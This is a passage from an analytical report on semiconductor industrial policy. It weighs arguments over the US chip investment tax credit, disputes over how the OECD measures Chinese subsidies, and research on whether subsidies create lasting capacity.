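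The critics cannot easily claim that the credit has no effect, given their own arguments about tax. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, warns that very heavy taxes on AI would push its development offshore. If AI companies would move to avoid a tax, some chipmakers would presumably move to collect a 35% credit. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the credit attracts fabs but pays too much for each one.

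### Lobbying and conditions

Anne Krueger gave the standard account of the third problem in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). When a government hands out something valuable, such as import licences, companies spend real resources competing for it, and the total they spend can come to much of what the licences are worth.

The history of the chip credit fits this fairly well. By June 2024, industry lobbyists were already trying to extend it beyond 2026, according to testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2024). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to open the credit to companies that build AI data centres. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) objected that the request went as far as steel parts for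 the power grid. In May 2026 the chip industry and 17 other business groups asked Congress to cover chip design and research too. One bill would add upstream materials, and another would confirm that the credit covers chips made in space, as Leddy describes. But lobbyists do not get everything they ask for, and neither bill would give OpenAI what it wanted.

Critics also contradict one another about the conditions attached to government support. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Last Gasps of Bidenomics* accuses the Biden administration of "ideological sidetracking" and favouritism in running the programme. But other critics object that conditions were missing. Pollard and Brown fault the same programme for failing to rule out buybacks, and the House Republicans complained that the credit had no guardrails to stop companies from shifting investment to China. The Trump administration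 dropped some of the child-care requirements and began to ask for shares.

A flat credit gives officials fewer chances to add conditions or do favours than grants do. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) calls the credit even more important than the programme's loans and grants. The critics rarely admit the trade-off in careful selection, which can reduce windfalls but gives officials more discretion and lobbyists more decisions to influence.

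### The AI boom and Cato's case on the credit

The critics' newest argument is that chipmakers no longer need help. Tax Foundation researchers cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few of the largest American AI and cloud companies will make $581 billion in capital investments in 2026. Lincicome, quoted in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, says data centres "will be built without all the subsidies". The same demand should pay for the chips inside them. The Congressional Research Service found that some chipmakers seem to have timed their fabs to suit customer demand even when they had grants.

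On November 12, 2026, seven weeks before the credit was due to end for new projects, Michel argued that letting it expire is the "easiest way for Congress to stop subsidizing data centers and the AI buildout". On this view, the money Congress gives to chipmakers ends up benefiting the buyers of AI chips, some of the richest companies in the world.

How much of the tax credit reaches chip designers depends on how far manufacturers lower their prices. Suppose that plant and equipment make up half the cost of a logic die and that the fab passes on the whole 35% credit. The die then costs 17.5% less. But logic dies are only 13 or 14% of what the big designers spend on accelerator components, so their component bill falls by about 2.4%. The same calculation for memory, which is 63% of the bill, gives a saving of 11%. That saving would require American-made HBM, and SK hynix has only recently broken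 ground on a plant for AI memory in Indiana. While memory is scarce, its makers can charge what buyers will pay and keep the credit for their shareholders.

Michel's description looks overstated for now, because most leading-edge wafers still go into other products and the credit also covers mature chips for cars and appliances. AI and cloud businesses do seem to expect some benefit, since the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026) reports that their trade groups signed the May letter. If Michel is right, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, is in an awkward position, because he called for an extension of the chip credit on August 5 and proposed a new tax on data centres the next day.

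Chipmakers may build too few fabs even when demand is strong, because they remember earlier gluts. All three makers of HBM lost money on memory in the slump of 2023, and a fab started today might open during the next slump. If this caution is sensible, a subsidy would only help cause another glut. But a subsidy is justified if customers would lose much more from a shortage than chipmakers would gain by preventing it. The largest customers can deal with this themselves by paying for capacity in advance, as some have reportedly offered to do at SK hynix, but smaller buyers can't.

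A bigger gap in the argument is that it doesn't address where firms will build. High accelerator prices reward new capacity anywhere, and the cheapest place to add it may well be Taiwan.

### Alternatives to subsidy

The critics' main alternative is a tax code that treats all investment alike. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, argues that a tax rule open to businesses generally, such as a sales-tax exemption for production inputs, is not a subsidy. In testimony to Congress, Michel (2024) favoured lower corporate tax rates and full expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment at once instead of over many years.

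Under full expensing at a tax rate of 21%, the government in effect pays 21% of the cost of a fab and later takes 21% of its income, so a fab worth building without the tax is still worth building with it. But with a 35% credit, the company bears only $13 billion of the cost of a $20 billion fab. If it deducts that $13 billion, the fab pays off for the company as long as its future income is worth at least $13 billion today. If the income is worth no more than that, the fab has to provide another $7 billion of benefits that the company cannot sell to be worth building for the country.

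Neutral treatment is also much less generous. Deducting $20 billion immediately, instead of evenly over ten years, is worth about $1.1 billion to a profitable company at a 6% discount rate. American companies can already deduct equipment this way. The Heritage Foundation's *Slowing Data Center Construction Signals the Need for Pro-Growth Reforms* recommends that Congress make immediate deduction permanent for structures too, because short deadlines don't suit projects that take years to plan. Gelsinger makes the same argument for extending the chip credit. But immediate deduction would close only a small part of the cost gap with Asia, so the critics have to accept that some fabs will go abroad.

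Other proposals would narrow that gap directly. Faster permits would cost the treasury little, though people living near a fab might lose some protection. More visas for skilled workers might have helped TSMC when it could not find people to install its machines in Phoenix. Cato favours more immigration, while Heritage has generally wanted tighter limits.

Research funding has wider support among economists, including many who oppose subsidies for chip factories, because a company can seldom keep the benefits of basic research to itself. The Trump administration, however, has cancelled most of the CHIPS Act's research awards while continuing to pay for factories.

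Open trade would let the United States keep doing what it does best, designing chips. Nvidia earned a gross margin of 75% in its 2025 fiscal year on GPUs that other companies built abroad, according to the CCIA, a technology trade association. At that margin, a $40,000 chip costs Nvidia $10,000 and leaves $30,000 for its engineers, other expenses and profit. Americans would also benefit from fabs that allies subsidise, such as TSMC's in Kumamoto, without paying for them. But allies might serve themselves first in a crisis, and TSMC's Dresden venture has already promised priority to certain European orders.

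### War, blockade and rival subsidies

Security is the hardest problem for the free-market case, because a company that buys its chips from Taiwan doesn't account for the harm a blockade would do to carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces. Ramzanali makes this point about the CHIPS Act, whose public goals go beyond what any one company has reason to pursue. Before the Act, TSMC's plants in Taiwan had nearly 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips.

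Free-market economists have long accepted an exception for national defence. Adam Smith, who opposed most restrictions on trade, defended Britain's shipping laws in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) because "defence, however, is of much more importance than opulence". The critics can accept this exception and still oppose the tax credit. If the armed forces need secure chips, the defence budget could pay for them openly, and Congress could compare the cost with that of ships or missiles. But defence purchases alone would not help carmakers or hospitals. The credit is too broad, since it is also available to fabs that don't matter for security.

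The other reason leaving investment to firms may not produce a market result is that rival governments subsidise their own industries. Park reports that Gelsinger uses flat screens as an example. China made almost none in 2004. After heavy spending by its central and local governments, it had 72% of the world market for liquid-crystal displays in 2024, and Samsung and LG had left that business for a newer kind of screen. Gelsinger thinks China is now doing the same in chips. A company that decides not to build a fab because it expects subsidised competition is responding to Chinese policy as much as to demand.

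The critics have a fair answer about screens, since Chinese taxpayers helped to pay for televisions bought in other countries. A report by congressional Republicans on the Joint Economic Committee adds that answering subsidies with subsidies can start a subsidy war. Whether the critics' answer also holds for chips depends on whether the cheap supply would continue in a crisis. Samsung and LG could move to another product, but a country that had closed its last leading-edge fab would need years to replace it.

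### Disputes about facts and about values

This dispute is partly about facts, and a hypothetical example shows which ones matter most. Suppose each fab receives a $7 billion credit, but half would have been built anyway. Taxpayers then spend $14 billion for each extra fab. If the chance of a blockade is 2% a year, the chance of at least one over 15 years is about 26%. Ignoring other benefits and the time value of money, each extra fab would have to prevent about $54 billion of losses in a blockade to justify its cost. If nine in ten fabs would have been built anyway, it would have to prevent about $270 billion.

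Nobody knows the chance of a blockade, and estimates of the share of extra fabs are rough. But better evidence could at least narrow the disagreement over these questions and over how far Chinese subsidies push down chip prices.

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how much a country should pay to avoid a small chance of disaster. They can also disagree about how much it matters that part of the money is a gift from taxpayers to shareholders, some of them abroad, for fabs that needed no help. A strict libertarian may think such a gift wrong even if the programme does more good than harm. Pollard and Brown, who want domestic chipmaking, might accept some waste to get it. The conditions attached to subsidies are disputed too, since one legislator may see child care at a chip plant as a distraction while another sees it as a fair return on public money.

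## How large the subsidies are

China spent about $142 billion on chip subsidies between 2014 and 2023, while the United States committed $39 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*. The article takes both figures from a think-tank report, and they measure different things. The American figure matches what Congress set aside for CHIPS Act incentives, only about a third of which the Commerce Department had paid out by April 2026. It also appears to exclude the investment tax credit, which alone would cost about $96 billion if a third of the $825 billion that companies plan to invest in the United States earned the full 35%. The Chinese figure ends before the third phase of the Big Fund and seems to include the first two, which bought shares that the state can later sell.

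Most budget announcements have similar faults as measures of subsidies. The announced size of a fund covers many years of investment, and Chinese guidance funds had invested only about half of their commitments by 2025. A comparison can count a loan programme at either the loan amount or its expected cost, which are $75 billion and $6 billion respectively for the CHIPS Act. It may also omit local support. According to the OECD, 70% of World Trade Organization members filed no subsidy report in 2025, up from 23% in 1995.

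Counting policy measures instead of money doesn't make subsidies easier to compare, because a government that publishes each grant separately appears to intervene more than one that announces a single large programme. Studies that count published measures have found more industrial policy in advanced economies than in China, according to the OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025).

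### What 525 companies received

The OECD measures subsidies by looking at the companies that receive them. In June 2026 it released a public version of MAGIC, a database of subsidies to 525 of the world's largest manufacturers in 15 sectors between 2005 and 2024. According to *About MAGIC*, OECD staff collect the figures by hand from annual reports, bond prospectuses and similar documents. They count grants, income-tax concessions and below-market borrowing. A company's accounts include money from every level of government, so this method captures city and provincial support that national budgets do not show.

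These companies received $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of their revenue. The share was higher only in 2009, when sales collapsed and governments rescued carmakers. Over the two decades, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much relative to revenue as firms based in OECD countries, depending on the region. The long-run averages in the table come from the South China Morning Post, and those for 2024 come from *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026), a summary by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

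| Where firms are based | Subsidies as a share of revenue, 2005–2024 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Nearly 2.5% | 3.1% |
| North America | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Europe | Under 0.5% | About 0.5% |

Chipmaking is among the five most subsidised sectors. Subsidies to chipmakers average just over 2% of revenue worldwide, but for Chinese chipmakers they reached nearly 10% in 2021 and 2022. BOFIT puts the Chinese figure at over 8% in recent years.

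These ratios depend on sales as well as subsidies. Chipmakers received more in 2024 than in 2023, but their sales grew by 30%, so the ratio fell slightly. An AI boom can make the industry look less subsidised even as governments pay it more. Small firms also tend to have higher ratios than large ones, and Chinese chipmakers are small compared with Samsung or TSMC. When the OECD first studied chip subsidies in 2019, TechNode (2019) reported that Samsung and Intel had received amounts similar to those of some Chinese firms. A subsidy of $1 billion is 10% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 1% for one with $100 billion. Both companies can buy the same machines with the money, but it matters far more to the smaller one's survival.

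The database also groups firms by where they are based, which is often not where their subsidies come from. TSMC's grants in Arizona and Kumamoto count as support for a Taiwanese company, and American chipmakers have had tax breaks in Malaysia and Singapore. Nearly all the support for Chinese firms, however, comes from China. MAGIC is therefore good evidence of how much help Chinese companies get, but it can't be used to rank governments by generosity.

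Subsidies vary widely among firms. In an earlier version of the database, the median subsidy was 0.7% of revenue a year. In 75 cases, a firm received more than 15% of its revenue in one year, and about 80% of those cases involved Chinese firms. Some chipmakers stayed above that level for at least four years.

### From subsidies to market share

According to the most quoted estimate, subsidies explain almost 60% of Chinese firms' gains in world market share. The estimate builds on the OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025), which compares each firm's subsidies, as a share of revenue, with the average for its competitors. The paper then tests whether firms with a larger subsidy advantage gain more market share in the same year.

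Governments may choose firms that are already growing, so a simple correlation between subsidies and market share would prove little. The study deals with this in two ways. One method uses only the part of a firm's subsidies that an outside factor can predict, and the other reweights the firms so that heavily and lightly subsidised ones are otherwise alike. Depending on the method, an extra subsidy worth 1% of revenue raises a firm's market share by 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points. By comparison, the median firm's share moves by only 0.12 points in a year.

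The OECD then multiplies this effect by firms' actual subsidy advantage and divides the result by their actual gain in market share. For example, suppose a firm's subsidies, as a share of revenue, are 4 percentage points higher than its rivals' every year for ten years. If each percentage point adds 0.1 points of market share a year, the predicted gain is 4 points. If the firm actually gained 8 points, subsidies explain half of the gain. By the same calculation, subsidies explain 22% of the gain for all firms that grew between 2005 and 2023, and 59% for Chinese firms as a group.

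The Chinese figure is higher because Chinese firms received more subsidies. The OECD found no evidence that a subsidy of a given size raises their market share more than it raises other firms'. The 59% figure is proportional to the estimated effect of a subsidy, which varies threefold between methods. If it was calculated from the highest estimate, using the lowest would reduce it to about 18%.

The report attributes 59% of the Chinese gains to subsidies and leaves the rest to other causes, although China's commerce ministry complained that it attributes them "solely to government subsidies", according to the South China Morning Post. The 59% is an estimated average across many industries, so it doesn't measure the effect on chips in particular. When the study tested grants, tax concessions and cheap loans separately, most of the effects on market share were too uncertain to distinguish from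 zero. The study also counts sales everywhere, not just exports, as BOFIT describes them. Chinese firms in most sectors gained mainly at home, where barriers to foreign competitors may have helped. Chips are one of the exceptions, because Chinese chipmakers sell more abroad.

The study found no significant gain in profits, and either no gain or a loss in productivity growth. The OECD suggests that subsidised firms won sales by cutting prices or by deterring competitors from investing. That explanation fits the results, but the study did not measure firms' prices.

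### The benchmark for a cheap loan

Over half of the Chinese total for 2024 was below-market borrowing, at 1.7% of revenue. Grants came to 0.8% and tax concessions to 0.6%. Companies report their grants, but nobody reports the value of a cheap loan, so the OECD has to estimate it:

Below-market borrowing = debt × (benchmark rate − actual rate)

The actual rate is the interest a company paid in a year divided by its average debt. The benchmark is meant to be the rate a private lender would have charged. According to the OECD, it consists of a base rate, a margin for the company's credit risk and another margin for any government guarantee, including an unwritten one.

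A small change in the benchmark can matter a great deal. Suppose two companies each have revenue of 10 billion and pay 3% on their debt, but one owes 8 billion and the other 2 billion.

| Benchmark rate | Subsidy if debt is 8 billion | Subsidy if debt is 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 6% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

Each percentage point added to the benchmark interest rate raises the first company's estimated subsidy by 0.8% of revenue, even though its bank's lending has not changed. That increase alone is larger than the total subsidy European firms receive as a share of revenue.

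For China, the OECD's base rate is the Loan Prime Rate (LPR), a reference rate for pricing bank loans that is based on banks' own quotations. Zhu and Guo (2026), economists at the Chinese think tank CF40, call this a conceptual error in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. CF40's members come from government, finance and universities. Zhu and Guo report that in March 2026, 48.8% of loans were priced below the LPR, 9.3% at it and 41.9% above it. The LPR is thus closer to an average rate than to a floor, yet the OECD adds a margin for risk to it. Its method therefore counts even a sound company that borrows at exactly the LPR as subsidised. Zhu and Guo add that Chinese mortgage rates have been below the five-year LPR since 2023, yet nobody considers this a state subsidy to home buyers.

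Li (2026), in *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, tries to measure how much this matters. Li, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that for other countries the OECD mostly starts from the rates at which banks lend to one another, which are normally lower than the rates they offer companies. Li applied a simplified version of the formula to 147 large listed Chinese firms, changing only the base rate. For 2019 to 2024, the estimated subsidy was 5.65 times as large with the LPR as with the Chinese interbank rate, and 16.68 times as large as with government bond yields.

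Li seems to be right about comparability. An LPR already includes part of the margin that banks charge companies, so adding a full risk margin probably counts some of that margin twice. But the share of loans below the LPR can't show that Chinese loans are fairly priced. State banks make most of these loans, and if they lend too cheaply to everyone, the average rate will be too low. A comparison with the average Chinese loan can show which firms the banks favour, but not whether Chinese industry as a whole borrows cheaply.

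Even a drastic correction would not remove the gap. For 2024 alone, Li's multiples are 7.38 and 17.89. Dividing the OECD's whole borrowing figure by them would cut it from 1.7% of revenue to between 0.1 and 0.2%. Total support for Chinese firms would then be 1.5 to 1.6% of revenue, compared with 1.2% in North America and about 0.5% in Europe. This is a rough bound, since Li warns that the OECD's full estimate would not fall by the same multiples. It suggests that the gap with Europe exists on any benchmark, while much of the gap with North America depends on how one prices a loan. The 59% would change too, because the measure of subsidies behind it includes cheap loans, but it could rise or fall, since the effect of a subsidy would need to be estimated again.

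### Listed companies and their debts

Zhu and Guo's second argument does not depend on the LPR. They studied the accounts of more than 5,300 listed non-financial companies from 2018 to 2025 and divided the companies into a "new economy" and an "old economy", mainly by research spending and profitability. They argue that if cheap credit had built China's new industries, those industries should have done much of the borrowing.

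Construction, utilities and transport took on 51.1% of the new debt. Five newer industries, including electronics and computing, took on 22.3%, although they had about 44% of the companies. New-economy firms with many factories raised 60% of their outside funding by selling shares, and those with few factories raised 75% that way. Cash subsidies fell from 227 billion yuan in 2022 to 176 billion in 2025, and about two-thirds of them went to the old economy.

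This is useful evidence against the idea that bank loans drove all of China's newer industries. It is weaker as a reply to the OECD, because Zhu and Guo compare Chinese firms with one another, while the OECD compares them with their foreign competitors. A Chinese chipmaker could borrow less than a Chinese railway builder and still get far more help than Micron. The sorting also biases the result, because companies picked partly for their profits will need less debt. The sample includes only listed companies, so it leaves out Huawei, which is unlisted, and CXMT, which did not list until July 2026.

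SMIC is the most relevant company in Zhu and Guo's study. In 2018 the foundry received 1.1 billion yuan in grants, nearly 5% of its revenue and more than its profit. By 2025 its grants had fallen to 2.3% of revenue and 22% of profit. Zhu and Guo conclude that companies like SMIC now fund their expansion mainly from their own earnings.

The figures show that SMIC depends less on grants than it used to, but the government may not be paying it less, because the ratio of grants to revenue also halves if grants stay the same and revenue doubles. Grants were never the main way the state supported SMIC.

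### State shares in chipmakers

Most of the argument over the LPR matters less for chips than for steel, because chipmakers rely less on loans. Cheap loans make up about 55% of state support for Chinese industry as a whole. Even if they made up that much of Chinese chipmakers' support, which is an overestimate, excluding them would reduce that support from 8% of revenue to about 3.6%. That is still above the worldwide average for chipmakers, which is just over 2% with loans included.

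The larger problem for chips is that MAGIC leaves out equity. It would not count any of the 39 billion yuan that CXMT's sister company raised from government-backed investors in 2023. Zhu and Guo treat equity as market-based finance, but their figures don't separate private savers' money from the Big Fund's. The OECD thinks leaving equity out of MAGIC probably makes its estimates of support too low, particularly for firms based in China.

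An older OECD study, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, found that 21 large chip companies received more than $50 billion of support between 2014 and 2018. Unlike MAGIC, it counted below-market equity, which *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective* (Sauvage and Steidl, 2022) defines as state investment in firms whose returns stay below what private investors would demand. Cheap loans and equity together made up a third of the support. Chinese firms received 86% of the below-market equity, according to TechNode, and SMIC's total support came to more than 40% of its revenue. SMIC's grants in 2018 were about an eighth of that.

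The 40% figure is old, and SMIC is much larger now. The figure also depends on the return that private investors would have demanded, a benchmark at least as disputable as the LPR. Suppose the state owns shares worth 5 billion in a company with revenue of 10 billion, and earns 4% on them. If private investors would have demanded 10%, the subsidy is 300 million a year, or 3% of revenue. If they would have demanded 15%, the subsidy is 5.5% of revenue. Private investors in a new Chinese memory maker in 2016 might have demanded far more than that, or refused to invest at any rate of return.

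Investments that do well make the subsidy even harder to estimate. The Big Fund has a paper gain on CXMT, but this doesn't show that the state paid a fair price for a risk that private investors had declined, because the gain may be due to luck. Counting only the successful investments would also leave out the money lost in ventures such as Wuhan Hongxin.

The omission affects other countries' figures as well. When the US government turned Intel's remaining grants into shares, it moved $5.7 billion from a category MAGIC counts to one it doesn't. Rapidus has received some $17 billion from the Japanese state, but the database selects companies by size, so it is unlikely to include a foundry that has yet to produce in volume. The database also leaves out purchasing rules, tariffs, and cheap land and power. Li points out that many governments use such tools. The IMF does include land in its estimate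 that China's industrial subsidies equal roughly 4% of GDP.

Goldberg and colleagues (2024) inferred chip support from a model of the industry rather than from company accounts, and found that China's support was not unusual for the size of its market. Judging by company accounts, though, Chinese chipmakers get more support relative to their sales than foreign ones do, and MAGIC probably understates how much. No one knows whether the true figure is 10% or 30% of revenue.

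### What disclosure would settle

The dispute over loans would be the easiest to narrow. The OECD's public data give totals by sector, region and type of subsidy, but not figures for each company. Li notes that outsiders also lack the loan data and risk margins needed to reproduce the estimates. The OECD could recalculate the Chinese figures using an interbank rate and publish both versions without revealing any company's accounts. It could also publish the split between grants, tax concessions and loans for Chinese chipmakers, which would show directly how much the loan prime rate (LPR) matters for those companies' figures.

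Chinese companies would have to supply the rest of the data, and many are disclosing less. According to the OECD, many that once listed each grant now give a single total under "other income". Some large state-owned firms no longer publish their accounts online. American accounting rules, by contrast, have required companies since 2021 to report government assistance in the notes to their accounts. Measuring land subsidies would require separate records from Chinese cities, showing what each chipmaker paid and what the plot would have fetched at auction.

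For chips, the most useful record would be the price and terms of every state share purchase, and what private investors paid in the same round. Rapidus allows this comparison, because the Japanese government pays the same price per share as private investors. CXMT's first round would be harder to judge even with full disclosure, because the only investor besides Hefei was the founder's own company. The OECD is working on equity estimates for future versions of MAGIC.

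## Whether subsidies create lasting capacity

A subsidy creates lasting capacity if it pays for a plant the company would not otherwise have built and the plant keeps running after the support falls. A plant can meet one condition and fail the other. Micron's New York fabs may run for decades, but the company was already planning them when Congress raised the tax credit. The HSMC fab in Wuhan would probably never have been started without local officials' backing, but it never made a commercial chip.

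Subsidies can also bring forward factories that firms would have built anyway. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) simulated the Chinese car market without the national subsidy for buyers and found that electric cars would have spread about three years later. For chips, three years could matter a great deal if a blockade came in the meantime, but a government that gained only that time should not credit its subsidy with the whole factory.

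### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

In 2015 China announced Made in China 2025, a plan to lead the world in ten industries, including information technology. Boullenois and colleagues report that China later replaced many imports and built strong exporters, but still lagged in high-end chips. Their account of China's progress is fair, but it doesn't show how much China would have achieved without the plan.

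The effect of subsidies on capacity is hard to isolate, partly because demand also drives growth. CXMT, for example, grew fastest during an AI memory boom that Hefei's officials did not cause. Governments also tend to pick firms that are already doing well, a problem the OECD had to work around when it estimated market-share gains. And companies act on subsidies they expect. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) found that hiring picked up when the Senate passed a precursor bill, so a comparison needs to start before the Act was signed.

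Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the money. Some compare supported firms with similar firms that got less support, but this fails if the two groups would have diverged anyway. Others model how firms set prices and decide to invest, fit the model to data, and rerun it with the subsidies removed, which fails if the model is wrong about how firms behave. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau think, in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (2026), that systematic research of either kind on China is still at an early stage.

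### Learning by doing in wafer prices

Learning by doing is the main reason to expect that temporary support could have lasting effects. If costs fall as output accumulates, a fab that starts out on subsidies may eventually compete without them.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) estimates how fast foundries learn. It uses a quarterly survey in which chip designers report what they paid for wafers, how many they bought and how complex the chips were. The 17,089 responses run from 2004 to 2019 and cover about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for chip designers. The survey gives each foundry's country but not its name, so the study treats each country as a single foundry, which is roughly right for Taiwan (TSMC) and China (SMIC).

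The survey has prices but no costs. Goldberg and colleagues first estimated how readily buyers switch between suppliers, which indicates how large a markup each foundry can charge. They then worked back from price to cost, allowing for the fact that a foundry that expects to learn will charge less today in order to produce more. Finally, they related cost to experience:

cost = A × H^γ

H = 1 + own output on the process + α × own output on other processes + μ × other countries' output on the process

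Here A covers wages, chip complexity, and fixed differences between countries, processes and quarters. All output figures are cumulative. When γ is negative, cost falls with experience, and each doubling of H reduces cost by a fraction 1 − 2^γ, called the learning rate.

| What a foundry can learn from | γ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own output on the same process | −0.066 | 4.5% |
| Its own output on any process | −0.191 | 12.4% |
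| Its own output, and other countries' output on the same process | −0.364 | 22.3% |

In the last version, α is 0.18 and μ is 0.14, so a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own wafer as from a foreign wafer on the same process. But there are far more foreign wafers, so most foundries probably learn more from them in total than from their own production.

Suppose a foundry has made 100,000 wafers on a process and foundries in other countries have made 1 million. Leaving aside its work on other processes, its experience is 100,000 + 0.138 × 1,000,000, or 238,000 wafers. If a subsidy leads it to make another 100,000, its experience rises to 338,000 and its cost per wafer falls by 12%.

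That may still not be enough for the foundry to survive. Suppose half of the foreign wafers came from one rival that is otherwise identical. The foundry's wafers would cost 39% more than the rival's before the subsidy and 23% more afterwards, assuming the rival made nothing in the meantime. If the rival kept producing, it would keep learning and the gap would be wider. This is one reason why governments so often renew "temporary" support for followers.

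#### How firm the estimate is

The spillover estimate depends on the prices followers charge. When Chinese foundries began making 90-nanometre chips, they charged much less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had at the start, and their prices then fell slowly. Goldberg and colleagues take the low starting price as a sign that China had learned from the leaders, but it could also mean that the state subsidised early production. They can't rule this out, but point out that followers in other countries show the same pattern. This only partly answers the objection, since those countries' governments could also have subsidised early production.

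The estimate has also changed a lot. In their October 2025 slides, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues put the learning rate at 44%, twice the figure they published four months later. In both versions, the estimated rate is higher when foreign experience is included. The data exclude memory chips and the newest manufacturing processes. For DRAM, the closest relative of HBM, Irwin and Klenow (1994) found learning rates of 20 to 30%.

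Some firms pay for their own learning by accepting lower profits at first, as TSMC seems to do. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the typical profit margin on Taiwanese wafers would have been 8.6 percentage points higher in the short run if the foundry had ignored learning when it set prices. Morris Chang recalled doing the same at Texas Instruments in the 1960s, cutting prices every quarter even when the market didn't demand it.

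### Spillovers and a subsidy race

A government that subsidises a foundry pays the full cost, but foreign foundries gain some of the know-how and foreign customers get some of the benefit of lower prices. Each government acting alone therefore has a reason to spend less than would be best for all of them together. If several subsidise at once, each gains something from the others' spending. This is why Goldberg and colleagues think a subsidy race in chips could become a "race to the top".

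The paper's formula also implies that a subsidy race leaves every fab with less experience if it splits the same output among more of them. A single foundry that makes 1.2 million wafers on a process has 1.2 million wafers of experience. If two foundries in different countries make 600,000 each, each has the equivalent of about 683,000, and their wafers cost 23% more. Buyers might recover some of that through competition, and a second source would be very valuable in a blockade.

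Goldberg and colleagues plan to simulate a race but have not published results. The London School of Economics reissued their paper in August 2026, and the abstract still lists the simulations as future research. *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, a related paper by Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues, finds that learning multiplies the effect of a subsidy, while competition between countries for buyers such as Nvidia weakens it.

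*Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024) simulated a subsidy contest across 22 sectors and found that most large economies gain if each sets the ideal rate for every sector. It then drew China's rates at random, from a tenth of the ideal to nearly twice it, while other countries kept their ideal rates. In 1,000 draws, China tended to gain only a little, and in many it lost. Governments don't know the ideal rates, so the random version is probably more realistic.

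*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) models how leading-edge foundries decide how much to spend on research and where to build. In the model, the best American subsidy is small when the risk of a trade disruption is low, because much of the benefit goes abroad. The risk must reach 35% to justify the CHIPS Act's original 25% tax credit, and presumably must be higher to justify today's 35% credit. At a 20% risk, a 25% American subsidy would raise consumer welfare in other countries by 4.6%, mostly through faster innovation. Miao does not estimate the actual risk, so someone who thinks a disruption is unlikely can accept the model and still oppose the credit.

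### Made in China 2025, firm by firm

Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, compared firms directly. The government never published a list of the firms it supported under the plan, so they searched listed companies' annual reports for the plan's name and treated manufacturers that mentioned it as participants. Their main sample covers 1,657 manufacturers from 2011 to 2018, including 718 participants.

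The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in productivity instead of levels. If participants' productivity rose by 8% and other firms' by 7%, the estimated effect is 1%. The comparison removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as size, and of anything that affected all firms in the same year.

| Outcome | Estimated effect on participants |
|---|---|
| Subsidies for innovation | About 20% higher |
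| Total subsidies | No clear change |
| Research spending | Up by 0.45% of sales, from an average of 3.9% for all firms |
| Patents, productivity and profit margin | No clear change |

The study found no clear change in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs), but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 2% to a rise of nearly 5%. This is good evidence against a large gain by 2018 but weak evidence against a modest one. Extending the data to 2021 gave similar results. The patent result is the least reliable, because participants' patenting was already on a different trend and officials used patents to choose firms.

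Stanford SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief on the later journal version, notes that the other firms received just as much support overall. The study therefore compares two groups of firms that the state subsidised in different ways. It tests whether the plan's label added anything, which is a much narrower question than whether subsidies work. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) looked more broadly at direct subsidies to listed firms and found little sign that they raised productivity.

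Studies of cash subsidies may also miss support that came through bank loans. *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that small technology firms in the plan's industries received significantly more bank loans, but no significant increase in direct subsidies. Before the plan, firms whose mix of capital and labour suited their region tended to patent more. In the targeted industries that link disappeared in 2015 and 2016, which suggests that easy credit went to firms with weaker prospects. From 2017 the plan no longer had a measurable effect on the link.

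These findings apply only loosely to chips. The results are averages across industries that include tractors and medicines, and the sample excludes companies that had not gone public, such as YMTC and CXMT. Productivity is also an awkward measure for a chipmaker that is expanding, since a half-empty fab looks unproductive until it fills up.

A subsidy's design may matter more than what it is called. *Gains from Targeting?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) studies a Chinese programme that subsidised purchases of advanced equipment instead of favouring particular firms. The programme raised investment and improved firms' performance, especially among firms that had been short of finance. The American tax credit works in much the same way, but Intel and TSMC do not lack finance the way a small Chinese manufacturer does.

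### Shipyards

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, studied Chinese shipbuilding, where the state clearly did create capacity. China set out in the 2000s to become the world's largest shipbuilder. The economists used data on individual firms from 1998 to 2014 to model when firms enter the industry, expand, produce and leave. Because much of the support was hidden, they inferred it by attributing to subsidies any entry, expansion and production beyond what shipyards' costs and ship prices could explain.

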